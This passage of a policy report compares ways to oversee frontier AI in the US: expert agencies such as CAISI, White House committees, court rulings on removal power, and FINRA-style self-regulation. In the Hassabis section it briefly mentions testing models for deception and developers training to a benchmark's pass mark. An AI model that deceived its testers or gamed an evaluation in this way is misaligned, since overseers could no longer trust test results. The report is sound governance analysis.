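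The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the two jobs conflicted over reactor accidents. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an official study of the worst possible accident and found that larger reactors could do much more damage than it had estimated. The commission did not release the work until 1973, when critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam kept most of the emergency cooling water from reaching a mock reactor core. The commission then issued interim rules for cooling systems, and at public hearings that began in 1972, some experts from its own laboratories testified that the rules were inadequate.

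A joint committee of Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission throughout and had unusually strong powers over it, but the committee's members were among nuclear power's keenest supporters and had little wish to slow it down. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency.

Separation removed the conflict in the mandate but did not guarantee good regulation. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, four years after the new regulator opened. A presidential inquiry then recommended replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator, partly because its members could not tell who was in charge. Jimmy Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power.

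The Commerce Department has a milder form of the old commission's conflict of interest. Its main purpose is to help American business, and since 2025 it has run a programme to sell American AI systems abroad. CAISI's instructions include resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A report that an American model was unsafe could reduce the exports the department promotes.

Some differences favour the department. It does not build AI models, and it enforces export controls, which often cost American companies sales. NIST has been part of Commerce for more than a century and has kept a good reputation for measurement. CAISI's 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet openly described an American model's weaknesses. The conflict would become more serious if Congress let CAISI hold up releases, because each refusal would hurt an industry that the commerce secretary is supposed to help.

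Moving CAISI might not solve this. Some lawmakers have considered putting it in the Department of Energy, but that department absorbed the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that developed nuclear power, and it has large AI projects of its own. The Super Intelligence Force has the most direct conflict, since Trump gave it both jobs.

### Whom Americans trust to oversee AI

None of the main surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked people to choose between an expert agency and a White House committee. The closest is a poll of political battlegrounds that found overwhelming support for a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. But people who support an agency might also support a committee.

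When pollsters offer independent experts as an option, experts usually come first. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported this from a Gallup survey about safety tests, and Fathom's *AI Governance* reported it from a question about trust. Without that option, opinion is more divided, as in a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) described in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used a RAND survey to ask who should run the most capable systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) compared government-led standards with company-led ones.

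| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Nationally representative sample of adults | Who should test the safety of AI systems before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" first; of the other choices, public-private and multinational partnerships together took more than half |
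| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI? | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | 2,036 people, online | Whom do you trust to ensure guardrails on AI? | Independent experts 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, online | Company-led or government-led safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
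| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

Wording explains some of the differences. AIPI described the company-led option as one in which companies would evaluate themselves, which makes it sound less attractive. In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters who should have "a great deal of responsibility" and let them name more than one group. The tech industry was named by 54% and the federal government by 51% (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

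Fathom's results also vary. Fathom (2025) put trust in the federal government at 35%, while Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported 42% for federal agencies, citing Fathom's research from that year. Fathom takes no money from AI companies, but it campaigns for a larger role for outside experts, so it has a stake in the results.

The results are only mildly encouraging for an expert agency. In Fathom's latest survey, 71% trust experts but only 51% trust federal agencies, and the agency's staff would be both experts and federal employees. When people hear "independent expert", they may picture a university professor rather than a federal employee. They are less keen on politicians. Only 11% wanted the president to regulate AI in the Fox poll, which suggests little support for a committee of his officials, though the question did not mention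 one.

Americans distrust their government on AI but want it to act. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. Yet Verasight found that 80% would give it the power to block a risky system, and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to lead, and the remaining third were unsure.

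Trust in federal experts also depends on who is president. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. A change in the agencies' methods cannot explain both shifts. An AI agency that published every test it ran might still lose the trust of many of the losing party's supporters whenever the presidency changed parties.

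## Which arrangement withstands political pressure and changes of government

A new president may dismiss an AI agency's director, cut its budget or give its work to someone else. The president can end an executive committee even more easily, often by signing one order. A company that expects the rules to disappear in two years has little reason to build its safeguards around them.

### Why politicians tie their own hands

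The political scientist Giandomenico Majone explained independent agencies mainly as a way for politicians to make credible promises. Politicians face an election every few years, and a policy that is best over ten years may hurt them this year. People know this, so they discount what politicians promise.

Inflation is the standard example of why a government might hand decisions to an independent body. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and unions and employers agree wages on that basis. The government can then let inflation rise to 5%, which makes labour cheaper for a while and creates jobs before an election. The unions see this coming and demand raises that assume 5%, so the country gets 5% inflation and no extra jobs. If the government hands interest rates to a central bank that it can't easily overrule, the unions can believe the 2% promise.

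An AI agency might similarly help a government keep its promises. A government could promise to publish every bad test result, but that promise would be hard to keep if a popular American model failed a month before an election. A company that expects officials to give way will spend less on safeguards.

Majone distinguished delegating to get expert help from delegating to make a promise believable. A politician who wants expert help should choose people who share his aims, and supervise them. To make a promise believable, he needs people who will refuse when he asks them to break it. A committee of the president's own appointees can provide only expert help.

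Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) opens with the claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". Moe argues that the groups that win a fight over a new agency know they may lose the next election, so they protect the agency from future opponents with detailed rules and limits on political control, even though these also make it clumsier for their own side. The losers usually have enough votes to demand changes, and they ask for features that will make the agency less effective, such as divided authority and long procedures.

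One of Moe's cases was workplace safety. In 1970 unions wanted the Labor Department to write the rules, inspect factories and punish offenders, while business groups wanted separate boards. Congress gave the rules and inspections to the Labor Department, research to an institute in the health department, and appeals to a new three-member commission.

The House bill to put CAISI in statute looks a little like one of Moe's compromises. It would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would keep the centre's tests voluntary and would expire after five years. Its drafters may have had ordinary reasons for those limits, but a statute will not necessarily produce a strong agency.

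### Evidence from central banks

Central banks offer the best evidence on whether insulating an agency from politics works, because most countries have one and inflation is easy to measure. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. They found no link between independence and growth or unemployment.

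Earlier studies of central bank independence in poorer countries had given mixed results. *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), by Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, covered 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that more legal independence went with lower inflation. The link was stronger in more democratic countries but also appeared in undemocratic ones.

The main objection is that the causation may run the other way. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. The economist Adam Posen argued that banks and other lenders, who lose money from inflation, lobby for low inflation and an independent central bank to deliver it. Alesina and Summers's comparison cannot rule this out. Garriga and Rodriguez's data cover many countries that changed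 their laws, which helps, but governments often reform the central bank as part of a wider campaign against inflation.

Turkey's experience shows more directly how dismissing a central bank governor can affect inflation. In March 2021 President Erdoğan removed the governor two days after the bank raised interest rates to 19%. It was his third such dismissal in under two years. The bank later cut rates, and inflation rose from about 16% to more than 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere in that period, but few countries had inflation close to Turkey's.

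Laws also matter less than practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks* (1992) that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide. They suspected that a central bank lacked independence if its governors typically lasted less than four or five years, because governors who rarely outlast an election probably serve at the government's pleasure. Here too, high inflation may sometimes cause governors to be dismissed.

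The evidence applies only partly to AI. Central banks have a single number to aim for, and the public can see within a year or two whether they missed it. It would be harder to tell whether an AI agency had become timid. The studies support the modest claim that officials behave differently when politicians cannot easily remove them.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

For 90 years, for-cause removal protection was the main tool for insulating American agencies. It rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing him of any fault. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and involved no executive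 power. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. In March 2025 Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute allows dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts.

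Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. His officers exercise that power for him, so he must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts. Otherwise voters could not fairly hold him responsible for what those officers do. When he can dismiss them, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts classed the commission's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies as executive power.

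He added that protecting officials from the president does not take them out of politics, because they then depend more on Congress. In support, he quoted *Presidential Administration* by Kagan, who joined the dissent.

Roberts's reasoning is also unfavorable to committees. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people at the top "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The ruling does not prevent Trump from having a Super Intelligence Force, but he would be doing what Hamilton feared if he blamed its four leaders for his own decision.

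Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that stability and impartiality are also constitutional values, and that Congress should decide how to balance them against presidential control. She pointed out that presidents could already steer the commission by choosing its chair and influencing its budget, and that its priorities had shifted under each of the last four presidents.

Her most useful point for anyone designing an AI agency is that the other safeguards depended on removal protection. A president who can dismiss members at will can get around a limit on members from one party by dismissing the other party's members, end a seven-year term whenever he likes, and shrink a board to its chair. The commission had only two members left when the ruling came. The ruling therefore removes one of the seven features of independence that Datla and Revesz identified and weakens three more.

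Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies broad powers on the assumption that presidents would not control them. Now a president can use several agencies at once against a business he dislikes, and Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back.

The ruling is already relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, chaired by Andrew Ferguson. Before it, Trump could take away Ferguson's chairmanship but needed cause to remove him from the commission. Now he can remove Ferguson for being too hard or too soft on a company.

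### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the central bank the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), with Roberts leading a different majority of five. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in August 2025, after an official accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence to get better mortgages. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

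The majority let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her a fair chance to answer. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that requirement. Roberts also held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, since otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal and governors would vote with that risk in mind.

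Roberts used history to explain why the Federal Reserve may have this protection. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became nearly worthless. Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" and put the power to create money elsewhere, which is close to Majone's argument. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control, and Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as their descendant. He also quoted Hamilton's fear that the mere suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit.

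The ruling protects Fed governors only narrowly, and presidents may still dismiss them if they establish cause more carefully, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, and Sotomayor asked why the same reasoning should not protect agencies unrelated to money.

An AI agency probably could not use the Federal Reserve's exception to the president's removal power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception "at this time" and suggests that courts will look for similar bodies from the founding era. The nearest match to a testing agency may be the Mint Board of 1792, whose members checked samples of the new national coins. But Roberts wrote in *Slaughter*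 that the president could remove even the Chief Justice from that board.

### What protection Congress can still give

After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly cannot protect the head of an AI agency from dismissal if the agency writes binding rules, decides on releases or takes companies to court. Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out a law against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".

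An agency that only tests and reports might keep its independence. Roberts left open the status of bodies whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature", and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. CAISI's voluntary tests might fit that description. Compulsory tests are harder to classify, though the agency would have a stronger case for independence if the Justice Department, rather than the testers, enforced the duty to submit a model. Sotomayor was less hopeful, and listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects more lawsuits over which agencies the ruling covers.

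The director of a modest testing centre such as CAISI might be easier to protect from dismissal than the chair of a powerful commission. If the Commerce Secretary appointed CAISI's director, the director would probably be an "inferior officer", a legal term for someone who works under an official the president has appointed. Older rulings let Congress protect some inferior officers from dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists such protection among the questions that remain open.

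Congress has other tools, none of which depends on how that question comes out:

| Protection | What it makes harder | How a president could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A statute creating the agency | Abolishing it or changing its mission by order | Dismiss the director or leave the post empty |
| Civil-service staff | Dismissing an engineer for an unwelcome finding | Reclassify the job as a policy post |
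| Multi-year money | Starving the agency in a single budget | Delay the spending |
| A duty to publish, with deadlines | Shelving a result quietly | Publish late, or claim a security exemption |
| Senate confirmation of the director | Installing an obvious loyalist | Rely on acting directors |

Civil servants are less protected than they were. Gorsuch noted a 2026 rule that moves tens of thousands of jobs into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal, on the ground that they influence policy. An engineer who measures how often a jailbreak works should not fall into that category, but one who also advises officials about releases might. Congress could settle the matter by naming the testing jobs in the statute.

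Giving CAISI five years to spend its money matters partly because a president would find it much harder to withhold the money until it expires. In August 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let the White House withhold most of that sum while a lawsuit continued.

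The duty to publish probably matters most, because it applies to whoever holds the director's job. A president could replace a director who published an embarrassing result, but the successor would still have to publish the next one. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies.

It also lists stronger measures, such as requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a vote larger than a simple majority. These seem unsuitable for AI. A quorum rule can leave a body unable to act after the president dismisses its members, as happened to the privacy board, and a commission that must win over the minority party might not be able to stop a dangerous model in time.

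### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had most of what supporters of an expert agency want. It had a statute, a large technical staff, income from fees and five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. On 13 June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". In July E&E News reported that a member of DOGE had told the commission to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or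 Defense departments had already tested.

Hanson lost his job a year before *Slaughter*, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally the law. Even then, a president could get around removal protection by dismissing an official first and arguing in court later.

The statute protected the institution better than it protected its members. The commission kept its licensing power, and Trump still had to go through it to change its rules. Opponents could comment on the new rules and challenge them in court. In June 2026, by contrast, officials stopped CAISI's reports with a single unpublished instruction.

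### CAISI's record

CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher, and removed him after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and CAISI has had no permanent director since. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that officials confirmed Fall's departure on 20 July, less than three weeks after Fable returned to the market.

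By the rule of thumb for central banks, this turnover would suggest very little independence. However, people sometimes leave small offices for personal reasons, as Fall may have. Burns's removal is stronger evidence, because four days is too short a time to show that someone is bad at running a testing centre. The political consequences of dismissing him were evidently minor.

The two name changes are weaker evidence. Stanciuc describes the first, which dropped the word "Safety", as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight, but the British institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025 and went on to become the more productive tester of the two. A new name does harm mainly if the office's mission changes with it, or if foreign partners and recruits can no longer tell what the office is for.

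The White House has since drawn CAISI closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. On 8 November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described CAISI's informal reporting line to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Neither report shows that anyone altered a finding. But an informal arrangement may leave no document for Congress to request or a court to review, so outsiders would have trouble detecting any interference.

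CAISI outlasted the administration that created it, won new testing agreements, and kept testing models after it stopped publishing. It did so largely by becoming useful to a president who had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy. An office with no legal protection can last that way, but it has to accept whatever job the next president gives it.

### How long orders and task forces last

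When the US administration changed in 2025, even a weak AI agency outlived the White House committee that had worked alongside it. Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, had created a White House AI Council of senior officials. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the council ended with it. The AI Safety Institute, announced in the same week as the order, carried on inside the Commerce Department.

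DOGE had an even shorter life. Trump created it in January 2025 and scheduled it to end in July 2026. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the personnel chief who now helps lead the task force, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" any more as a central body. Its effects lasted longer, since the government did not rehire most of the people who had left, and a committee that no longer exists can't correct the lasting effects of its work.

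David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that changes of political control were one of the main causes. In later work he found that agencies with more insulation from the president tended to last longer. This may be partly because Congress insulates the agencies that already have the most support.

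Some White House arrangements last. Ronald Reagan ordered White House review of major regulations in 1981, Bill Clinton replaced the order in 1993, and presidents of both parties have kept the system since. CFIUS also worked for decades under an executive order. Both gave each new president more control over the government, so none had much reason to abolish them. A White House body for AI might survive for the same reason, but a new president could keep the committee and reverse all its safety decisions.

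The Super Intelligence Force has not reached its first deadline, and Trump could extend it or let it lapse. If it is still working in January 2029, his successor could end it on the first day in office.

### The case for letting voters change it

A body that is protected from political change is also harder for voters to correct. In 2024 Americans elected a president who had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. If Congress had already created a powerful agency with protected leaders and its own funding, that agency could have continued the policy he had campaigned against. Some supporters of an agency would have welcomed that, but the same protections could also shield leaders who think the danger is exaggerated.

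Early mistakes are also likely in a field that moves this fast. Biden's order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough measure of a model's power. Within a year, OpenAI had shown that a model could improve greatly by spending more computing time on each answer, which the threshold missed because it counted only training. Officials could change the threshold without Congress, but not if Congress had fixed it in a statute.

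Trump made a version of this complaint in his 2025 order on nuclear power. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to finish, but only two of those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved since had entered commercial service. High costs, weak demand and the Three Mile Island accident explain much of that decline, so the figures exaggerate the regulator's part in it. But both parties complained about slow licensing, and a regulator that people blame only for accidents has little reason to hurry.

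Too much insulation from politics can shorten an institution's life. Andrew Jackson attacked the Second Bank of the United States as corrupt and beyond the control of ordinary people. He vetoed its new charter in 1832 and won re-election that year. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after a series of financial panics that Roberts attributes in no small part to Jackson's campaign. A president could attack an AI agency in the same way if most voters thought it was keeping useful technology from them.

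Voters can correct an agency through Congress, without the president dismissing anyone. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors faster and to consider the benefits of nuclear power. Biden signed it, and the commission began to change its procedures. Legislation takes longer than a dismissal, and too long for an AI emergency, but it lets a new majority change an agency's mission without influencing its findings in particular cases.

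The objection is much weaker against insulating tests from politics than against insulating release decisions, because election results don't determine whether a jailbreak works. If Congress protected only the testers and their duty to publish, a president elected on a promise to speed up AI could still allow the release of a model the agency had rated dangerous, but the public could read the rating.

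## Designs that combine the two

Protecting the testers while leaving release decisions to politicians is only one way to divide oversight, and some of the bodies involved can be private or belong to a state. For example, an industry body might write the standards, while private auditors test the models, a cabinet secretary decides which releases to delay, and a court hears a company's objections.

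Three of the five designs discussed here are proposals for the United States, and the other two are law, one in the European Union and one in New York.

### How self-regulation works in finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, is a private non-profit, but brokers have to join it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can veto or rewrite its rules. FINRA's staff inspect brokers, and a broker who disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

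Congress has used similar arrangements, in which a federal agency supervises a self-regulatory organisation, for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. It gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that role for the grid in 2005, although *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to supervise such an organisation. An AI body could therefore report to an agency other than the SEC.

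### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board, and would have the industry pay most of its costs. The scheme has four steps:

1. The body sets benchmarks. Any model that scores high enough counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not the public can download it.
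2. Developers voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for cyber and biological dangers and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The companies would thus decide on release at first, and the body would take over later. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough. He does not say who would punish a company that broke the rules, or whether the body would publish its test results.

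The strongest argument for the scheme is that it could afford experts. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark salary for a good AI engineer, about five times the top of CAISI's normal pay range. He doubts Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. The companies already pay such salaries and could easily fund a testing body that did the same.

Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and David Sacks thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, objected that the scheme needs independent audits and a clear route from voluntary to compulsory tests. Hassabis does promise a compulsory stage, but he sets no date for it and does not say who would judge whether the tests were ready. If the companies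 have a say in that judgment, they may keep delaying the compulsory stage.

In the podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, described a problem with compulsory tests. Once a model has to pass a benchmark, developers start training it for that benchmark, because that is much cheaper than making the model safe. A developer that knows the pass mark can also run the test privately and submit the model only when it is sure of the result. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests, which would help with both problems.

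### Where Bessent's plan stands

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, the new regulator would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies frustrated by the handling of Fable and GPT-5.6. Bloomberg could not establish what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what part the SEC would play.

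The plan has since stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the makers of the most advanced models. On 29 September Trump accepted the companies' own promises instead. The White House accord lacks the supervising agency and compulsory rules that give FINRA its authority.

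Hassabis told reporters that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). That now looks very unlikely. But Bessent, who backs the idea, sits on the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026), and he could raise it again when the task force settles the government's role in February.

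Bessent said in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Any design with a pass mark raises the question of liability, because a company sued over a disaster will point out that its model passed. Congress could specify in the statute that passing a test is no defence.

### The credit-rating objection

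Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. An agency that insisted on a low rating risked losing the bank's next bond to a competitor, and the agencies gave their highest rating to many bonds that later failed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluators.

The comparison is a little unfair to Hassabis, because an AI company that had to join a single national body could not take its fees to a rival regulator, just as a stockbroker who dislikes FINRA cannot. The greater danger is that the members act together to keep the body's rules mild and its budget small.

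FINRA's record somewhat supports that worry. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay one every few years than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG's own analysis of public records identified at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG is not neutral, because it works for lawyers who bring securities cases.

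Thomas proposes two remedies. He would charge the companies that supply computing power instead of the AI developers, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. He would also give independent governors a majority of two or three on the board. But each new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. Thomas wants this rule so that the industry respects the people chosen, but it would let the industry reject any candidate who seemed likely to be strict.

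A self-regulatory body also depends on the agency above it. Steele (2026) argues in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that such bodies can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight. The SEC has thousands of employees and can investigate a broker itself if FINRA fails to. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, which has a few dozen employees. Companies might pay for an excellent private testing body while the government lacked the staff to notice if its standards slipped.

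### Giving public power to a private body

American courts don't allow Congress to give private companies power over their competitors unless the government supervises them. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission approved them.

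Courts still disagree about how much supervision is enough. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court found the arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022 because the commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the commission that power the next month. In 2024 the same court objected that the authority could still enforce its rules with too little supervision, while two other appeals courts found no such problem. In November 2024 another dispute reached FINRA, when an appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling a broker until the SEC had reviewed the case.

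These rulings weaken one of the main arguments for the design. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that enforce the law. Thomas argues that the president could not control a private board, because only the board could remove its own members. But a government agency that the president controls would supervise the board. If that agency can rewrite the board's rules and veto its members, the president can influence the board through it. If it cannot, a court may decide that Congress gave the board too much power.

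Thomas suggests a compromise in which the agency could change rules only on listed subjects and would have to publish its reasons, and the board could take it to court. That would probably help somewhat by making political interference slower and more visible, but a determined president could still get his way on most rules.

A scheme with legal force would also need a statute. Without an exemption from competition law, rival companies that agreed to slow their research might face lawsuits for acting as a cartel. Thomas thinks the president could start without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets companies cooperate on national defence under government sponsorship.

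### Licensed auditors

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would leave testing to private auditors that compete for the work. CAISI would license and supervise them. Every frontier company would need a licensed auditor, but Transformer points out that the company would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and it would still decide whether to release a model.

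If each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, the credit-rating objection applies fully, because a company could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be and how a regulator might prevent it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of factories there. The factories had always chosen and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when actual emissions were above it.

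For half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

CAISI could likewise assign AI auditors, pay them from a fund that all the companies support, and repeat some of their tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because few firms can audit a frontier model and two testers can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. CAISI would also need many more engineers to repeat the tests, but the results would help the licensing agency tell when to revoke a licence.

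### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Unlike the House draft, it would not require evaluators to have a licence. But it would let the government block a model if officials first convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
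|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private auditors with a licence from CAISI | Evaluators who need no licence |
| Who can stop a release | Only the company | A court, at the government's request |
| Main weakness | A company may ignore a bad audit | Nobody vouches for the evaluators, and the legal test is very strict |

Anthropic's draft would have protected the company well in June. On the published evidence, a judge would probably have refused to keep Fable offline for 18 days, and would have been right. But the judge would probably have refused a two-day pause as well. Officials often need a pause because they don't yet know how bad the danger is, so it makes sense to require much less proof for a suspension of a few days than for a long one.

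The word "imminent" is also a poor fit for dangers that build gradually. A model that helped a laboratory automate its research might make a catastrophe more likely without any particular disaster being close. The plan Anthropic published in June, as Khan described it, would have let the government block a model simply for failing its tests, so the October draft looks like a retreat. The Next Web reported that the June plan would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that passage.

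### Separate money for standards, tools and tests

Nguyen and colleagues think a board with the right members cannot make an industry-funded body independent. They would split the work three ways and pay for each part differently:

- **Standards.** A neutral body defines what "safe" and "tested" mean, and takes no money from AI companies.
- **Tools.** The companies pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. All evaluators use the same tools, so their results are comparable.
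- **Evaluation.** Public-interest institutions run the tests. The research institute RAND might handle national security, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, civil rights.

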